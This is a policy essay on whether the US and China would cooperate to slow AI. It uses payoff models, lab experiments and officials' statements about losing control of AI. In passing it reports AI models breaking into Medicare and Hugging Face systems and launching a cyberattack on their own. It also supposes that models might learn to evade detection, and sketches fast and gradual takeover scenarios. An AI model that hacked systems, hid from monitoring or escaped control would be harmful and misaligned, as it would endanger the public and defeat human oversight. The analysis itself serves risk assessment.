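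The payoffs are invented, but the point applies generally. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that states can tolerate less reliable verification as the consequences of racing get worse. Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be visible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. They concede that cheating could become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

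One objection to this argument is that a slow lead might still become decisive if rivals saw it coming but did nothing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a country could build a decisive advantage over several years, with more time for safety work than Katzke and Futerman allow.

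Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead could improve safety, because a country a year ahead could spend some of that year on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This is a good reason to want a large lead, but it does not help two countries that are nearly level, because neither has a year to spare. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan works only if China does not attack first and the United States uses its lead for safety.

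The most difficult objection comes from Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions. They assume that a state cares most about its own survival and sees being at a rival's mercy as just as bad as human extinction. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, it will go ahead. An agreement helps only if it brings the chance of China building one below 10%. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe to avoid falling behind.

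Even a good agreement might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At the start of a pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after 24 months the follower would need only 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that a pause of several years would need limits on chips as well as on training.

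### Unequal and delayed harm

The next step is to let the harm differ between states. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also assume that the harm is shared. The omissions they list include the possibility that one country is better than another at pushing the risks onto others. We know of no published model that varies both the size and the timing of the harm between states, so the following example is our own.

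A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. If both states pause, each gets 0.5. Each state that races creates an independent 15% chance of catastrophe, whoever wins. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins 90% of the time, and two racing states are equally likely to win. When both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, so the chance of catastrophe is 27.75%.

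| This state | Its rival | Expected value to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C |
| Pauses | Races | 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C |
| Races | Races | 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C = 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

Mutual pause is stable if a state does at least as well by pausing as by racing alone:

0.5 ≥ 0.765 − 0.15C, so C ≥ 0.265 / 0.15 = 1.77

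A state would pause even against a racing rival if

0.085 − 0.15C ≥ 0.36125 − 0.2775C, so C ≥ 0.27625 / 0.1275 = 2.17

Both states race when C is below 1.77, and above 2.17 pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between these thresholds the states face a trust dilemma, and the trust they need falls quickly as C rises. At a C of 1.8, a state should pause only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. At 2.0 it needs to be 38% sure, and at 2.1 only 15%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a worse catastrophe makes imperfect verification more acceptable.

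If a takeover would be quick and worldwide, both states might face a C of 3. Each would then get 0.5 from a mutual pause and only 0.315 from racing alone, so both would pause even without a treaty.

Now suppose one state still faces a C of 3 but its rival faces only 1, perhaps because the rival has automated less of its economy and expects to recover sooner. The rival gets 0.615 from racing alone, which is better than 0.5, so it races. The cautious state still pauses, because racing too would lower its expected value from −0.365 to −0.471, but it is left with most of the risk and little chance of winning.

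The two states have room to bargain because the rival gains only 0.115 by racing instead of joining a mutual pause, while the cautious state loses 0.865. The cautious state could offer trade, technology or security guarantees worth a little more than 0.115 to its rival and still be much better off. But each state's numbers are on its own scale, so they do not show how much the cautious state would give up by making the offer. The offer would also have to continue for as long as the rival was tempted to race.

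Delayed harm can undo cooperation even when both states would suffer equally. If both face harm of C = 3 but discount future harm by 10% a year, harm that arrives after *t* years counts as 3 × 0.9^*t*.

| Years until the harm | Weight the states give it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | Both pause |
| 2.5 | 2.31 | Both pause |
| 4 | 1.97 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 1.77 | Mutual pause is barely stable |
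| 10 | 1.05 | Both race |
| 20 | 0.36 | Both race |

Mutual pause stops being stable when the harm is more than about five years away. In *AI 2027*, most people die about two and a half years after the takeover, which is soon enough for both states to pause. A gradual loss of control over ten or twenty years would restrain them only if they thought it much worse, with C above 5.1 at ten years or above 14.5 at twenty.

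This result assumes that the benefits of winning arrive immediately. If the benefits and the harm were both ten years away, discounting would reduce them by the same proportion and leave the choice unchanged. But AI could well bring profits and military strength years before a gradual loss of control became painful. Leaders may also discount more steeply than their countries should. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces a presidential election every four years, so short-term considerations can override the country's long-term interest.

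This example leaves out one advantage of slow progress because its states choose only once. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which either country might develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people in most or all thinking tasks) in any round. If one country starts racing, the other can punish it by racing from then on. The threat of punishment can keep both cautious when the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round and ordinary AI benefits them more if both are cautious than if both race. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. If the breakthrough could come next month, a country might win before the other had time to punish it.

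### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

Small changes in the inputs can move the thresholds a long way. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the example and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Mutual pause is stable above | A state pauses against a racing rival above | If one state faces C = 3 and the other C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 2.17 | The first pauses, the other races |
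| Each racer brings a 5% risk | 7.10 | 7.50 | Both race |
| Each racer brings a 30% risk | 0.43 | 0.83 | Both pause |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time | 0.63 | 0.83 | Both pause |
| Mutual pause is worth 0.3 | 3.10 | 2.17 | The first pauses, the other races |
| Mutual pause is worth 0.8 | Any C | 2.17 | Both pause |
| Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe | 1.96 | 21.67 | Both race |

Whether states pause depends heavily on the risk from racing, which helps the Manhattan Trap argument. If the rapid progress that made winning decisive also raised the risk from 15% to 30%, even a C of 1 would be enough for both states to pause. But a government that believed its engineers could keep the risk to 5% would race unless it thought a catastrophe would be more than seven times as bad as winning would be good.

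The five-year limit is just as sensitive to the assumptions. If each racer adds a 12% risk, a mutual pause is stable only when the harm is less than two years away. At 20%, the limit is nine and a half years. The limit rises slowly with C, and doubling C from 3 to 6 adds only six and a half years. A state that thought extinction 100 times as bad as winning was good would support a pause even if the harm were 38 years away. With C at 3, a state that discounted the future by 3% a year instead of 10% would keep to the pause if the harm were up to about 17 years away.

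The most important disagreement may be over how much a pause is worth. We set its value at 0.5, assuming each state keeps an equal chance of winning safely later. If that win took five more years, the same 10% discount would cut the value to 0.3. At a C of 3, each state would then race if the other paused and pause if the other raced, so the likely result is that only one races. But a government that mainly wants security might value a reliable pause at 0.8, since nobody would dominate it. Mutual pause would then be stable even if C were zero. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want security, which helps explain why they are more hopeful about cooperation than writers who think governments want to dominate.

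The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, shows how much this choice matters. It sets the value of mutual pause at 0 and assumes that a lone builder always wins. Mutual pause is then stable when the chance of catastrophe is at least 1/(1 + C), where C is how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. A 10% risk is enough if C is 9, and a 1% risk is enough if C is 99. This answers the commentator Hunter Ash, whose claim that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%" would be true only if C were 1 or less. But at a 15% risk, the post's formula requires a C of 5.67, more than three times the threshold in our example, mainly because the post makes winning so much more attractive than a pause.

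A comment on the post raises a different problem. A leader might hope that superintelligence would cure ageing, and so see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. That leader's C could be far lower than the country's.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The last row of the sensitivity table uses Roussel and colleagues' assumption that the race ends when one state wins, so only the winner's safety matters. This barely changes the threshold for a stable mutual pause, but it raises the threshold for pausing while a rival races tenfold. A state that believes its rival is already racing can do little to prevent a catastrophe by holding back, but if it races too, it might at least win. The state that faced a C of 3 in the unequal case would therefore stop pausing and join the race.

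Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning furthest. Tan argues that once a race is under way, each state would suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival caused it. The harm, C, therefore cancels out when a state compares racing with pausing, so even an enormous C does not deter anyone. Suppose we change our example so that the two states' AI systems have the same hidden flaw, and two racers are no more dangerous than one. Against a racing rival, a state gets 0.085 − 0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. Racing is better by 0.34, however large C is.

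Tan's result is consistent with the case for an early agreement. If neither state has started racing, the first to do so creates a new risk, and the expected harm from that risk does not cancel out when the state compares racing with pausing. Tan makes the same distinction, noting that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins. In our modified example, mutual pause remains stable when C is above 1.77, but once either state expects the other to race, no value of C will return them to a mutual pause.

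A faster takeover gives states more reason to cooperate but makes it less useful for one state to hold back alone. If the first misaligned superintelligence would overpower everyone within weeks, the harm is large, equal and close, which gives both states good reason to agree on a pause. But a second state joining the race adds little danger, because the first system to escape determines the outcome. Each state therefore gains little by pausing alone and has to trust the other to pause too. In a gradual loss of control, every country that hands over more work to AI may add to the total harm, so holding back does some good even if others do not. But the harm is also further away and less equal, so governments may not care enough to hold back.

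Tan proposes two remedies. Private liability would impose an extra loss only on whoever deployed the unsafe AI, and prize-sharing would give the loser part of the winner's gains. In our example, if the winner gave the loser 30% of its prize, a safe win would be worth 0.7 and a safe loss 0.3. Mutual pause would then be stable if C were above only 0.41, and a state would pause even against a racing rival if its C were above 0.57. This would restrain even the state that faced a C of 1. But nobody could force a winner with a decisive advantage to share its prize.

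No court could collect damages from a superpower either, but regional harm might still make a state more careful at home. If each state's catastrophe stayed inside its own borders and its rival then won the race by default, a racing state would bear the harm from its own mistakes. A state would then pause against a racing rival once C passed 1.69, compared with 2.17 when the harm is shared.

A state also has less reason to seek an agreement if it expects a rival's catastrophe to stay in the rival's territory. With a C of 3, a state that paused while its rival raced would expect 0.235 if the harm stayed there and −0.365 if it spread. Moving to a mutual pause would gain it 0.265 in the first case and 0.865 in the second, so it would offer much less for an agreement in the first. If the harm from a state's own racing fell entirely on other countries, it would get 0.765 from racing alone and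 0.5 from a mutual pause. More suffering abroad would not change its choice unless it cared about those people or they could penalize it.

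## Do unequal risks and early warnings help or hinder cooperation?

The models in the last section assume that governments work out their interests and act on them. People often behave differently, so economists and psychologists have run experiments in which small groups must pay to avert a shared loss. They designed most of these with climate change in mind, and none involved AI, but the problem is similar because each player would like the others to pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone.

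Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, they may lose all of it.

*Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews this experiment and later ones that changed the rules. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), some players were richer than others and some groups could exchange promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), the exact target was hidden in a similar game with one round. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) combined unequal wealth with unequal risk.

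| What the experiment varied | Players in each group | What a failing group could lose | Share of groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss | Six, with €40 each | Everything left, with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% | None at 10%; 10% at 50%; 50% at 90% |
| Wealth and communication | Six, with €34 each, or three with €40 and three with €28 | Everything left, with a probability of 50% | Without promises, 50% of equal and 20% of unequal groups; with promises, 70% and 60% |
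| Certainty about the target and the loss | Ten, with €31 each | €15 each, or an unknown sum from €10 to €20 | Known target: 80%, or 100% if the loss was uncertain; unknown target: none |
| Wealth and risk together | Six, with 40 units each, or two with 80 and four with 20 | Everything left, with a probability between 50% and 95% | 88% if all were equal; 63% if only wealth differed; 75% if the rich faced more risk; 13% if the poor did |

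### Uncertainty about the limit

The payoffs partly explain the first result. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Groups had no financial reason to pay at the lowest risk and a strong one at the highest. Half of the high-risk groups still failed, though they came close. The players could not talk to each other, which probably made cooperation harder.

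Barrett and Dannenberg found that not knowing the target hurt cooperation far more than not knowing the size of the loss. Each of their players could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and if the group bought fewer chips than the target, each member lost about €15. When players knew the target was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups failed. These groups had proposed a total of about 166 chips on average and promised slightly fewer, but bought fewer than 80.

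The incentives explain why. If the target is 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth can save €15 by buying the last 15 for €6. This is a trust dilemma, because paying makes sense as long as the others pay too.

If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves each player €0.15 on average. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the whole group gains €2. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they all bought more chips, but nobody gains by doing so alone.

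A narrower range makes each chip more valuable to its buyer. With these stakes, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. The results of Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, fit this calculation well. No group succeeded when the range was 20 chips or wider, but 40% did when it was ten.

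For AI, the equivalent of the target is the point of no return, and nobody knows where it is. Two governments might agree that losing control would be terrible and still each hand a little more work to AI every year, because no single step seems likely to be the fatal one. Disagreement about the size of the harm may still matter, because in the experiment even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than the €6 cost of a fair share. A government that thinks losing control might do it almost no harm does not have the same reason to contribute.

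### Unequal wealth and unequal risk

In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, a computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three. If everyone had then paid €2 a round, the rich players would have finished with €26 and the poor with €14. But the poor could also expect €14 if they paid nothing more and took the 50% risk, so they had no reason to accept equal payments.

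The groups that succeeded solved this early. Rich players in these groups paid an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had paid about the same in total. Promises helped even though nobody had to keep them, perhaps because rich players could show that they intended to pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which communication also helped groups with members from different cultures.

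With only ten groups in each condition, the fall from five successes to two could easily be due to chance. Rich and poor players differed more clearly in their views of fairness, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreeing that the rich should pay more.

Cooperation collapsed when Burton-Chellew, May and West gave the higher risk to the players who were already poor. If everyone in an unequal group gave half their money, the group would reach the usual target of 120, and a rich player would keep 40 units. A rich player who gave nothing to a failing group could expect to keep 8 units at a 90% risk and 40 at a 50% risk, so paying brought no gain at 50%. But some of the less exposed rich players faced a 65% risk and would still have done better by paying, so self-interest explains only part of the collapse.

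A gradual loss of control could resemble either version of the experiment. The countries that use AI most heavily may lose control first, and they include the ones best able to slow AI development. That would be like the condition in which rich players faced more risk, where 75% of groups succeeded. But labour exporters, which cannot slow AI development themselves, may lose income long before the United States feels any harm. If Washington expected that pattern, it would be like a rich player with little at stake.

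Unequal risk seems to harm cooperation less when wealth is equal. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues gave four players £10 each and asked them to raise £24. If the group failed, two players had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90% chance. The safer players could expect £5 by paying nothing and £4 by paying a fair share, yet they paid about as much as the others.

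The source of the inequality mattered more. 76% of groups reached the target when a lottery decided who was vulnerable, but only 40% did when players' performance in a task decided it. Both the safer and the more vulnerable players gave less if they thought the difference was earned. Malthouse and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that varied risk without also varying wealth. One found that unequal risk made agreement less likely, and the other found no effect on success.

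### From small groups to two governments

Each of two governments has more reason to contribute than each of ten volunteers, because each gets a larger share of the benefit. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an unknown target, a €1 chip brought the group of ten €2, but the buyer received only €0.20 of that. If two players shared the same benefit, each would get €1, enough to cover the chip's price. The United States and China would each bear a large part of the harm from a worldwide disaster, so each has a stronger reason than a small country to help prevent it, even if the other does little.

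Most other differences make cooperation harder for governments than it was for the volunteers. Volunteers could see what everyone had paid after every round or at the end of the game, while a government may be unable to see what happens in a rival's data centres. A volunteer who refused to pay kept some money but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that raced while its rival paused might dominate that rival for decades.

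Governments also act on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), group members chose someone to play for them. They tended to favour representatives who contributed less than their share and pushed others to make up the difference. This strategy can work in a group with several generous members, but two governments that both tried it would fail.

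*How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a review of such experiments, criticises them for using a single all-or-nothing disaster instead of harm that varies over time and place. The games therefore resemble a fast takeover more than a gradual loss of control. Their success rates are weak evidence of how likely two governments are to cooperate. Their findings about incentives are more useful, particularly those on the effects of an unknown limit and of a powerful player who has little to fear.

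### When a rival loses more

The players in these games cared mainly about their own money, though some also cared about fairness. A government may also care about its position relative to a rival. This concern is central to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), in which the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state has to worry that a partner will use its share of the gains against it, because no world government protects states from each other. He quotes his fellow political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?"

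Grieco represents the concern with a sensitivity coefficient, *k*:

value to a state = own payoff − *k* × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

Suppose an AI accident would make one state lose 10 and its rival lose 30. The first state values the accident at −10 + 20*k*, where *k* is the weight it gives to the difference between their losses. If *k* is 0, it counts only its own loss. If *k* is above 0.5, it sees the accident as a net gain because its rival loses more, so it would reject an agreement to prevent the accident.

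The formula probably exaggerates how much governments welcome harm to others. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that all fear falling behind but not all want to get further ahead. A defensive state might not want its rival to suffer an accident but could still refuse to share the safety research that would prevent one.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains seriously impede cooperation mainly when there are only two states, because any improvement in one state's relative position is then a loss for the other. When there are more states, two that make a deal can both gain on the rest. If each state in the example compares itself with the average of all the others, and the agreement brings nothing to states outside it, the first state refuses when *k* is above 0.5 if there are two states, and only when *k* is above 2 if there are three. With five states, it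 always accepts, because it gains 10 while the others gain 7.5 on average.

This is bad news for cooperation on AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of other countries and watch each other most closely. The concern would weaken if more countries developed leading models, but people could then lose control of AI in more places.

Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the race as a trust dilemma, moderate rivalry makes restraint harder to start but doesn't rule it out. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will do so. That threshold rises to 33% if *k* is 1, and if *k* is above 4, the state shouldn't hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

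States have sometimes paid partners to accept a deal they disliked. Grieco notes that Italy and Ireland received subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and that Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank in order to attract Norway. But these countries did not expect to fight each other. Washington would find it hard to approve a payment to Beijing because the money would strengthen the country American officials fear most, yet the same concern makes a payment necessary.

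### How warning shots could help

A gradual loss of control gives people time to see things go wrong, which could change the minds of officials who now doubt the danger. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control, and that a certain kind of incident is five times as likely if this is true as if it is false. One such incident should raise the sceptic's estimate to 9%, and three independent ones should raise it to 72%. A fast takeover might produce only one such incident, or none that people could survive.

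Shocks have led rivals to cooperate before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests soon afterwards. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. But both superpowers kept building missiles after 1962. These agreements made accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous without requiring either side to stop competing.

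Laboratory evidence on warnings is modest. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave $40 to each player in groups of six and threatened them with the loss of 90% of their remaining money if the group missed a target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that were uncertain about the target received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

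| What the group learned | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target of $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| Range of $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning made no significant difference. The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42% to 61% could be chance. A total of $132 would have guaranteed success and cost each player only $2 more than a fair share of $120, but only 20% of the groups that received the precise warning paid that much.

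An AI incident would usually be more like the vague warning. If a model broke into a hospital network, officials might be convinced that the danger was real, but they still wouldn't know how much more they could delegate to AI before they lost the ability to stop it. They might learn more from yearly switch-off tests, like the one suggested for a tax office. If recovery took two days the first time, two weeks the next and two months after that, officials could see the limit approaching without waiting for a disaster.

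Harmful events can also weaken cooperation. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a paper about another cooperation game, mentions several studies of external shocks, nearly all of which found that people cooperated less. In the one exception, uncertainty increased cooperation between two groups. That setting is closer to the position of two rival states, but a single study is weak evidence.

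### How people could learn the wrong lesson

A government can treat a rival's accident as proof of carelessness. After Chernobyl, US regulators concluded that they did not need to change their rules immediately, partly because American reactors had a different design. They had good technical reasons, but an American official could make the same argument about a Chinese AI accident even if American models shared the flaw. A Chinese official could blame this year's Medicare break-in on OpenAI's poor supervision. If people cooperate less when they think others have earned their vulnerability, as Malthouse and colleagues found, this kind of blame could lead states to race after a warning that applies to all of them.

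Governments could test such a claim by putting their own models in the situation that caused the accident. If the models failed in the same way, officials would find it harder to blame the rival. But they might keep the result secret to avoid embarrassment or stop the rival from exploiting the weakness.

Countries may also adapt to repeated failures. Banks could keep manual backups, and hospitals could practise working without AI. This would reduce the harm and so weaken the reason to cooperate. In the last section's payoff example, a state that faced a C of 3 would pause whatever its rival did, but if adaptation halved its C, it would race. Racing would be reasonable if the protection also worked against more capable AI, but it may not. Manual backups protect a hospital from a faulty scheduling system but do little against an AI that deliberately attacks the backups.

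Finally, people may think they have solved the problem when they have only fixed its latest symptom. Developers can train a model not to repeat a particular break-in, and the number of reported incidents may then fall. This could mean that the models have become safer, or just better at avoiding detection. Christiano's concern that societies good at fixing small failures may never experience a medium-sized one applies here too. The companies that sell the models also have a commercial reason to call each repair a solution.

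Even governments that agree about the danger may use the extra time badly. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more its terms matter, and the more each side gains by holding out for better ones. If Washington thought it had ten years, it might spend the first three refusing limits on chips while Beijing refused inspections. The rival that was catching up would have another reason to wait, since it could expect a better deal later.

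Warning shots seem more likely to lead to agreements to share information than to a long pause. Either side can report accidents with little sacrifice and without giving up a lead. A pause requires both governments to believe that the limit is close, and Hurlstone, White and Newell point out that the best way to learn where a limit lies is to get nearer to it, but by then it may be too late to stop.

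## What do Washington and Beijing assume about losing control of AI?

We know of no document in which the American or Chinese government says whether it expects people to lose control of AI suddenly or gradually, whose AI would be responsible, or which country would suffer first. Either may have a secret assessment, but outsiders have to infer what they assume from speeches, regulations and spending.

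This evidence is hard to interpret. Officials in the same government disagree, and companies and scholars do not speak for the state. A policy can be evidence of what its designers expect. For example, a government that builds an early-warning system presumably thinks it will have time to act on a warning. But a government may also copy a policy from another field or adopt it for unrelated reasons.

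### Trump's "hoax" and his guardrails

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and he thought winning would help deal with the risks.

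A day later he wrote six posts on his Truth Social network. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into cities. He compared this fear to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

By November Trump had softened his tone. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS's *60 Minutes* the dangers were manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on them but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

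Trump's position changed less than it appears. He had already said "We can put guardrails" the day before he used the word "hoax", and his reason for resisting strict rules stayed the same. He moved from calling the danger imaginary to calling it manageable, but he has not explained what the guardrails should prevent. He could have hackers, job losses or an AI takeover in mind.

He also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, which is wrong if he meant regulation in general. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes binding rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI from 2023. These rules mostly control what information people see, so Trump is closer to the truth if he meant limits on how powerful a model may become.

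Trump's remarks suggest he believes people will keep control of AI whoever builds it. His claim that "whoever wins AI wins" makes sense only if the winner can tell its AI what to do. The harm he describes is the national decline the United States would suffer if China got ahead. He has dismissed a sudden takeover by robots but did not discuss a gradual one, in which ministries and companies hand decisions to AI one at a time.

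A strong president would be a poor safeguard against either a slow or a fast takeover. A loss of control that took ten or twenty years would continue long after Trump's term ends in January 2029. A fast takeover might finish before anyone told him about it, since Australia's prime minister waited a long time to hear about the Medicare break-in.

### What American officials fear

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for refusing to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress (CAP), a think tank critical of the administration. CAP says Bessent may mean that the United States would consider a pause if China joined, which would make the race a trust dilemma, or that Washington would refuse whatever China did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

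The remark shows what Bessent expects China to do, but not how dangerous he thinks AI is. In the version of our payoff example where only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, someone could agree with Bessent even if they thought losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good.

The administration's proposals deal more with people who misuse AI than with AI that nobody can control. In late August, Bessent previewed an agenda for talks with China that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The administration also wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and raised the idea of American and Chinese laboratories "policing themselves". The discussion of cyberattacks could cover attacks that an AI launches on its own, as OpenAI's did this summer. These proposals don't show which country the officials expect to suffer first.

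The administration has acted more cautiously than Trump talks. After an executive order in June, it created what CAP calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps suggest that officials don't think every warning about AI is a hoax.

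Even so, controls on releases protect mainly against misuse by customers. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins happened during OpenAI's own training and testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. If officials expected a takeover to begin inside a laboratory, they would probably want to supervise models long before release. The licensing rules may already require this, but they are secret.

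The system exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration reportedly considered acting against them but met strong opposition from American technology companies. The exemption suggests that officials do not urgently fear losing control of a Chinese model, although they may have just given in to the companies.

Some American analysts see Chinese AI as a serious danger. *Red Lines* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party treats them as tools of political control and economic dominance. This fear is mostly about what the Chinese government could do with AI it still controlled.

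### American companies and their staff

People at the AI companies come closest to expecting a sudden loss of control. CAP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed an open letter warning that AI could quickly become too capable for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI research, but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

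The signatories were warning partly about their own employers' products. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the break-ins they disclosed in July, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist has since written in favour of coordinating to slow down when necessary, and Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to do so. Neither company has begun a formal pause of its own.

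Company leaders also worry about China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei argued in a September essay that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its limits on chip sales. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". These aims conflict, because Beijing has less reason to cooperate with people trying to hold it back.

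### Xi, his diplomats and his spy chief

Xi Jinping has discussed loss of control more directly than Trump, though not in much more detail. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted AI to stay under human control at all times and proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

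Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the same concern about future technologies in general. She also notes that he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders fear misaligned AI as international safety researchers understand it.

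Early warning and emergency response help only if there is time to act, so Xi's proposals fit a gradual or regional loss of control better than a worldwide takeover within weeks. This is weak evidence of what Beijing assumes, because China's 2007 Emergency Response Law prescribes similar measures for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Xi's advisers may have applied a familiar formula to a new danger without thinking much about its speed.

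Xi did not specify whose AI might escape control. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, presumably a complaint about American restrictions. He discussed inequality in terms of poorer countries missing out on AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years. If people gradually lost control by becoming dependent on AI, spreading the technology faster could leave some of these countries more exposed.

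MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes two other Chinese officials. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. This suggests a danger that builds up visibly. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His description could fit a sudden escape. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample.

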